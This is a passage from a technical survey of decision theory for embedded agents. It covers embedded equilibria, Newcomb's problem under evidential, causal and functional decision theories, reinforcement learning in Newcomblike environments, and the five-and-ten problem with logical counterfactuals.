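Because embedded agents can settle into behaviour that is not a Nash equilibrium, Meulemans and his co-authors define new kinds of equilibrium. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. An agent may believe that the others' actions are linked to its own. An *embedded equilibrium* also requires a shared standard for working out what would happen if one agent acted differently. In Nash's theory, the standard is that everyone else's policy stays the same.

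In repeated games, embedded agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium if the true universe is among their hypotheses and they give every possible history positive probability. If their beliefs about themselves and about others are independent, Kalai and Lehrer's results hold again, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma counts as an embedded equilibrium, but the definition alone does not establish this. If both agents are certain to cooperate, the probability that one cooperates given that the other defects is zero divided by zero. Meulemans and his co-authors therefore suppose that both agents cooperate with probability $1-\delta$ and both defect with probability $\delta$, and take the limit as $\delta$ goes to zero. Each agent then believes that if it defected, the other would too, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth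 2.

A different limit gives the opposite result. If $\delta$ is instead the probability that this agent defects alone, the agents' actual behaviour in the limit is the same, but defecting is worth 3. We cannot tell from observation which limit is right, because no agent ever defects. In an embedded equilibrium, the modeller has to specify how the agents' policies are linked, for instance that a designer made the agents copies of each other.

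All of these results require the agents' hypotheses to include a universe that contains such agents, which is the grain of truth problem again. Meulemans and his co-authors solve it with reflective oracles, extending the earlier proofs to agents that are included in their own hypotheses. They also offer an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor with an oracle that answers questions only about the predictor's own next output. They had to prove that a consistent version exists.

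A reflective oracle must assign an arbitrary output to programs that never stop, which can distort a prior based on simplicity. The new inductor leaves those programs out of its predictions. But each inductor works with only one prior, and its programs can make only a limited number of queries for each bit they output, so its agents plan a fixed number of steps ahead.

With either device, the agents still have unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter say it is therefore unclear how reflective AIXI would treat recursive self-improvement. Using a limit-computable oracle does not remove the assumption of unlimited computation. A program can keep improving its guesses about the oracle's answers, but nobody can calculate how long it must run before a particular guess is right.

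## Choosing when the choice can be predicted

Agents that share an oracle can predict one another consistently, but an agent must also decide how to act when it knows someone has predicted its choice. Philosophers have argued about this since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle named after the physicist William Newcomb.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces an opaque box and a transparent box that holds \$1,000. It can take only the opaque box or take both. Earlier, a predictor put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and the agent knows all of this.

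| Agent's choice | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| Both boxes | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 |

*Evidential decision theory* treats the choice as evidence about what is in the opaque box. If the agent takes one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth $0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$ dollars. If it takes both, the opaque box is full with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth only $0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$ dollars, and an evidential agent therefore takes one box.

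Under *causal decision theory*, an agent judges a choice only by what it causes. The choice can't change whether the money is already in the box. If the agent thinks the box is full with probability $q$, one-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000q$ dollars and two-boxing is worth \$1,000 more, whatever $q$ is, so a causal agent takes both boxes.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the difference as a single term. Let $s$ be a hidden state of the world (here, whether the box is full), $a$ the action and $e$ the outcome. The two theories then use these probabilities:

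$$\text{evidential: } P(e \mid a) = \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s \mid a) \qquad\qquad \text{causal: } P(e \mid \text{do}(a)) = \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

An evidential agent updates its belief about the hidden state on its own action, and a causal agent doesn't.

In Newcomb's problem, evidential agents nearly always leave with a million dollars, and causal agents almost never do. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), criticize causal decision theory for leading to low scores on a broad class of problems where high scores are possible. Defenders reply that the causal agent never had the chance to take a full box and did as well as it could with the boxes it was given. Everitt and his co-authors cite a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 31.4 percent favoured two-boxing and 21.3 percent one-boxing.

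Evidential agents do badly in another example. A parasite makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it would be pleasant and can't cause an infection, but people who pet kittens are more likely to have the parasite. An evidential agent declines, so it misses the pleasure without improving its health.

With these prizes in Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has the higher evidential value if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. Everitt and his co-authors therefore expect similar problems to be fairly common, for instance when employers judge whether an applicant is trustworthy, or when someone can read an AI system's source code.

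A decision process needs one probability for each outcome of each action, and the story of the boxes doesn't specify which probability to use. A modeller can use $P(e \mid a)$ or $P(e \mid \text{do}(a))$, and each gives an ordinary decision problem with a definite answer. So the old formalism can express either version of the problem, but it provides no way to choose between them.

### Sequences of actions

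Everitt and his co-authors extended both theories to agents that act repeatedly. Their model is physicalist, meaning the environment contains the agent. A hidden state influences the agent's actions as well as its observations, and the agent's model of the environment includes probabilities for the agent's own future actions.

Evidential decision theory can be extended to sequences of actions in two ways, because an agent can update on its next action alone or on its whole future policy. Causal decision theory has only one such extension, because setting future actions by intervention gives the agent no evidence about the hidden state. The agent therefore predicts the same next observation whether it intervenes on its next action alone or on its whole future policy.

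| Problem | Updates on next action | Updates on whole policy | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | one box | both boxes |
| With a contract on offer | doesn't sign, one box | doesn't sign, one box | signs, one box |
| With a chance to look first | doesn't look, one box | doesn't look, one box | indifferent, both boxes |
| Kitten | doesn't pet | doesn't pet | pets |
| Kitten, with a doctor available | sees doctor, doesn't pet | no doctor, doesn't pet | sees doctor, pets |

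The contract costs \$300,000 and commits the agent to paying \$2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent that gets the offer before the prediction signs, because signing can influence the predictor. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the agent then expects \$690,000 instead of \$11,000. An evidential agent doesn't sign, because it would take one box anyway. But it refuses to look inside the opaque box, even for free. Once it knew the contents, its choice would no longer be evidence about them, so it would take both boxes. It expects an agent that would look and then take both boxes to find the opaque box empty.

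In the last row, the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. An agent that updates on its whole policy notices that it wouldn't pet a kitten, takes this as a sign of good health, and skips the doctor.

Everitt and his co-authors judge a theory by how much utility its followers get. Since each theory loses on some problem in the table, they conclude that neither is the final answer. They also describe two limits of their model. First, the agent has to give every action a positive probability, even though its real policy is deterministic, because otherwise it could not condition on the actions it rejects. Second, the causal agent's behaviour depends on what the modeller counts as hidden state. If the modeller uses a single hidden state and treats the contents of the box as a chance event that follows the choice, the causal agent takes one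 box, even though all the probabilities of actions and observations stay the same. They know of no general principle for deciding what should count as hidden state.

### When rewards depend on the policy

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, dropped the free policy assumption directly. Their Newcomblike decision process is an MDP whose transition and reward functions take the policy $\pi$ as an extra input. Their motivating example is a self-driving car. If such cars are known to drive cautiously, other drivers cut them off, so a careful manoeuvre has worse results for a car that is always careful than for one that is careful on randomly chosen days. (If a predictor guesses the action itself with fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomize unpredictably, an ordinary MDP is enough.)

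In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability $p$ that the agent will take one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. The opaque box is worth 10 when full, and the transparent box is worth 5. On average, the two actions and the policy as a whole are worth

$$\text{one box: } 10p \qquad \text{both: } 10p + 5 \qquad \text{policy: } p(10p) + (1-p)(10p+5) = 5 + 5p$$

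The best policy is always to take one box, for an average of 10. But whatever the agent's current policy, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one. Many reinforcement learning methods, including Q-learning, estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Such a learner comes to estimate a higher value for taking both boxes, so it does this more often. The opaque box is then full less often, and the learner ends up with 5.

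Bell and colleagues prove a general version, using the concept of a *ratifiable* policy from philosophical decision theory. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one available given that the agent follows that policy. Suppose a value-based learner explores every action forever, its estimates become accurate in the limit, and it comes to choose the action with the highest estimate. Then it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that stops exploring can get stuck on one-boxing, because it may never learn what two-boxing pays.

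If outcomes depend continuously on the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed point theorem, as Nash's did. But the learner may never reach that policy. In Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. Survival is worth 10. The agent does best by choosing each city with probability 1/2, which yields 5 on average and is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that nearly always takes whichever action currently looks best, and explores only occasionally, never gives the two cities equal probability, so it cannot converge.

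Softmax learners, which choose better-looking actions with higher probability, can mix actions. In experiments on a lopsided version of Death in Damascus, they reliably converged if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues then constructed a problem with three actions in which even these learners almost surely fail to converge. The only ratifiable policy is to mix the actions equally, but a learner close to that policy gets feedback that pushes it away. In rock-paper-scissors with a penalty for losing ten times the reward for winning, against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, learners swung between actions in ever longer cycles. Game theorists had known since 1964 that a similar learning method can cycle forever.

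One extra input is therefore enough to state the problem, and "the policy with the highest expected reward" is a clear answer to it. The usual methods of finding that policy fail because the best policy in Newcomb's problem does not satisfy Bellman's equation, which they rely on to calculate a policy's value from the values of single actions.

The obvious remedy is to evaluate whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) does this with the first working reinforcement learning agent based on infra-Bayesianism. When the opaque box can hold 10 and the transparent box holds 1, the agent takes one box if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55 and both if it is below, which is optimal. But the agent already had the predictor's accuracy and every payoff, so it had nothing to learn. Infra-Bayesianism's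 worst-case rule doesn't seem to affect the result either, since any agent that ranked policies by expected reward with the same information would choose the same way.

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues similarly extend the standard model in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*. Their environments can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done in situations that never arise.

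### Decision theories as operations on a graph

Mechanised causal graphs, which include a node for the agent's policy, let us compare the theories in one picture. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) draw Newcomb's problem with an arrow from the policy $\tilde{D}$ to the decision $D$ and a path from the policy through the predictor's method to the prediction $P$. The payoff $U$ depends on $D$ and $P$.

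An evidential agent conditions on $D$. Its decision is evidence about its policy, and so about the prediction. A causal agent intervenes on $D$, which cuts the arrow from the policy, so the decision carries no information about the prediction. An agent can also intervene on $\tilde{D}$, which changes both the decision and the prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid D=d] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{do}(D=d)] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{do}(\tilde{D}=\tilde{d})]$$

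Intervening on the policy added nothing in the 2015 model because it had no node through which a policy could affect a prediction. With such a node, a causal agent that chooses policies takes one box.

MacDermott and his co-authors use two more problems to distinguish the theories. In the first, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one if it expects the agent to take only that box when it sees it full. An agent that can see the million has no reason to leave the \$1,000 behind, whether it reasons causally or evidentially. But agents who reason this way usually find the large box empty, and they average \$11,000. An agent that takes only the large box when it sees it full averages \$990,010. To do this, an agent has to choose its policy without first updating on what it sees, which is called being *updateless*.

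The remaining problem is a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with the same source code. Its graph depends on what it means to intervene on a policy. It could mean altering the program in one machine, which leaves the other agent unchanged, or supposing that the source code produces a different policy wherever it runs, which changes both agents. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in a 2017 paper of that name, uses the second meaning. Its agents intervene on a logical fact about what their decision function outputs, while causal agents intervene on a physical fact about what their bodies do.

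| Theory | Operation | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | conditions on decision | one box | both | cooperate |
| Causal | intervenes on decision | both | both | defect |
| Updateless evidential | conditions on policy | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | intervenes on policy | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | intervenes on policy as a logical fact | one box | one box | cooperate |

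A causal agent could in principle learn its probabilities from a randomized trial that assigned actions to similar agents in a way the predictor could not foresee. An evidential agent needs only to observe what happens to similar agents. MacDermott and his co-authors point out that nobody can say how a functional agent would learn its probabilities, even in principle, because no experiment can change what a piece of source code means everywhere at once. They call this an epistemic problem and think solving it would take something like a formal theory of logical causality.

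Until such a theory exists, the modeller has to decide whether to draw a causal arrow from the agent's policy to the twin's. Ordinary causal calculation gives cooperation if the arrow is included and defection if it is not.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows its own program can run into trouble even without a predictor. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a choice between a \$5 bill and a \$10 bill. The agent wants as much money as possible and gets whichever bill it takes.

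The agent knows its own source code and that of its small universe. It spends a long time searching for proofs about what would follow from each action. If it finds a proof that taking the \$5 yields $x$, taking the \$10 yields $y$, and $x > y$, it takes the \$5. Otherwise it takes the \$10. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the \$5, even though it seems that no such proof could exist.

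Let $\varphi$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the \$5, it gets \$5, and if the agent takes the \$10, it gets \$0".

1. Suppose that $\varphi$ has a proof. The agent's search will find it, or another proof that favours the \$5.
2. The agent then takes the \$5 and gets \$5, so the first half of $\varphi$ is true.
3. The agent does not take the \$10. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of $\varphi$ is true as well.
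4. Therefore, if $\varphi$ is provable, it is true. The agent's proof system can establish this, because it can reason about the agent's code.
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can establish this can also prove $\varphi$.
6. So the proof exists, and the agent takes the \$5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though every step is valid and $\varphi$ is true. The mistake is in the agent's design. The agent treats "if the agent takes the \$10, it gets \$0" as a prediction of what it would get by taking the \$10, but the sentence is true only because the agent won't take the \$10. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent finds the proof by searching longer.

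The agent needs a *logical counterfactual*, an account of what would happen if its program gave an output that it provably doesn't give. Ordinary counterfactuals describe situations that could have arisen, such as rain on a day that was dry. But it is a contradiction for the same program to give a different output on the same input, and a contradiction implies anything. Conditional probability fails too. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent certain it won't take the \$10 has to divide by zero to calculate what follows from taking it.

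The order of the search matters. If the agent instead acts on the first proof it finds that compares the two bills, and checks shorter proofs first, it takes the \$10, because the honest proof is very short here. But a programmer could replace the universe with one that behaves identically and is much harder to analyse. The honest proof would then become long, while the spurious one would stay short because it doesn't depend on working out what the universe does.

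### Why uncertainty and exploration are not enough

Real agents are never completely certain what they will do. A little uncertainty removes the division by zero, but it doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the two bills can still find a spurious proof about that case.

An agent can also be uncertain about its own action for the wrong reason. Suppose an agent takes the \$5 unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, which happens once in a million times, and that a damaged agent takes the \$10 but drops it nine times out of ten. The expected payoff given that the agent takes the \$10 is then \$1. This number is well defined and accurate, but it leads the agent to keep taking the \$5, because it reflects what happens when a damaged agent takes the \$10 and the agent needed to know what would happen if it did so undamaged.

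Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random, so that it sees real results. This works for the two bills if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. It fails when others respond to what the agent normally does. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read its source code. A rare random theft might be profitable, because the interviewer can't foresee it or excuses it as a fluke. An agent that learned from such thefts would conclude that stealing is profitable, but nobody would hire it once stealing became its policy.

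The learners that Bell and colleagues study go wrong in the same way. When they explore in Newcomb's problem, they correctly learn that taking both boxes pays more under their current policy, but they don't learn what happens when that policy changes.

### Agents built on logical inductors

A logical inductor assigns sensible probabilities to statements it hasn't proved, and an agent can use these probabilities instead of proofs about its own actions. Scott Garrabrant shows in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that such an agent can still take the \$5.

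The inductor's probabilities are prices set by competing traders. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that taking the \$10 will turn out badly. Its bets are conditional on the agent taking the \$10, so they are cancelled if the agent takes the \$5. The bets move the prices, which leads the agent to take the \$5, so nobody tests the belief, and the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. One commenter replied that the trouble lies in the approximation, since an ideal agent that could settle every question of provability wouldn't need this kind of repair. Another thought that a logical inductor that gave proved statements probability 1 and obeyed the rules of propositional logic would get this example right. But Garrabrant wanted a method for problems in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to.

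Random exploration makes this agent take the \$10 nearly all the time. Garrabrant then adds a much larger reward for being *expected* to take the \$5, as measured by the agent's own probability that it will. That probability is the same whether or not the agent is about to explore, so the \$10 always looks better. The agent learns to take it and loses the large reward.

Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns updatelessness, which Demski and Garrabrant explain with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability $p$ that it is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars, so she loses nothing if she shows a low card. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, and she loses \$1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Alice does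 better by choosing a policy before she sees the card and keeping to it.

A Bayesian agent can do this by evaluating policies with the beliefs it had before it looked. A logical inductor has no comparable starting point when the "card" is the result of a computation, because its early probabilities come from very little computation, and nobody knew how to use them to choose policies. Without a way to do so, the agent is unstable, because before it did the computation it would have wanted to commit itself to a different choice. Even the Bayesian method requires the agent to have foreseen every possibility, which a small agent in a large world can't do.

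### Work in 2025 and 2026

Meulemans and colleagues try to do without logical counterfactuals. Their embedded agents treat their own actions as evidence about the universe they are in, and don't know which program they are running. Such an agent can consider any action without contradiction because, as far as it knows, its program might take that action. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this evidential reasoning suits an embedded agent better than a causal intervention does, since nothing outside the universe changes the agent's action.

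They also prove that a problem related to the five-and-ten problem remains. For any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy the agent's best response. For instance, an agent may believe that doing anything unusual is evidence that it lives in a universe with very low rewards. It then avoids unusual actions and never discovers its mistake, like the matching-pennies players who never departed from their habits. Forced exploration could let it discover the mistake, but it would risk doing something irreversible.

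Joint AIXI, the variant that predicts its own actions along with its observations, also reasons evidentially. Wyeth and Hutter identify its reasoning with the version of evidential reasoning that updates on the next action. They also describe a related way of combining hypotheses that seems to give some weight to both evidential and causal reasoning, but they do not develop it into an agent.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often claim one theory outperforms another without saying what performance means. To define it, Sjölander takes a standard causal model from statistics and adds variables for the decision theory an agent follows and the agent's own beliefs about the model. A theory's score is the average utility that would result if everyone in a population had to follow it. Sjölander proposes a new theory, in which agents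 maximize what they believe their own utility would be under each action, and shows that it is optimal by this standard under certain assumptions. In a problem with a predictor, a score like this depends on whether the modeller draws an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction.

### Stipulating what depends on what

The simplest reply to the five-and-ten problem is that a designer can draw a causal graph with an arrow from the bill the agent takes to the money it gets. Intervening on the choice gives \$10 for one bill and \$5 for the other, and the calculation doesn't use the agent's knowledge of its own code. Demski and Garrabrant accept that the right answer is easy to see from outside, but they think the designer has already solved most of the problem by dividing the universe into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole in it, a division that an agent inside the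 universe can't observe.

For many systems, the need for someone to choose the graph's nodes is not an objection, because the designer is outside the system and can choose them. It becomes an objection when an agent has to build its own model of unfamiliar surroundings. Suppose two AI systems share a base model but have different prompts and memories. A graph could represent them with one policy node, or with two that have a common cause, and functional decision theory can recommend different actions in the two cases. Changing one system's prompt doesn't settle which graph is right, because it shows only that the other system is physically unaffected, which both sides already accept.

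Designers also can't always determine an agent's decision theory by choosing how to score it. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that maximizes a score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected utility of the agent's action. The agent uses a decision theory to maximize its score, and the overseer uses one to compute expected utility. Which of the two describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation.

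Another reply is that an agent that doesn't reason about itself by proof never meets the problem. Such an agent does avoid the spurious proof. A Q-learner that tries both bills a few times will take the \$10 from then on, and people take it too. Demski and Garrabrant say they don't expect intelligent machines to fail in this way. They use the example because it exposes a gap in the theory of choice, which people somehow get around. The untested bets in a logical inductor and the self-confirming beliefs of Meulemans and colleagues' agents show that the gap also affects agents that use no proofs. Exploration deals with these when mistakes are tolerable and nobody is predicting the agent. When somebody is predicting it, the difficulty becomes Newcomb's problem, which value-based learners of the kind in wide use already get wrong.

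The solution may not require a theory of logical counterfactuals. MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory. It makes the same choices in all three of their problems, and it needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, which an agent can estimate by watching how others with various policies fare. Its weakness is that an agent has no data to condition on for a policy that no similar agent has followed, so its estimate of how the world would respond comes entirely from its prior.
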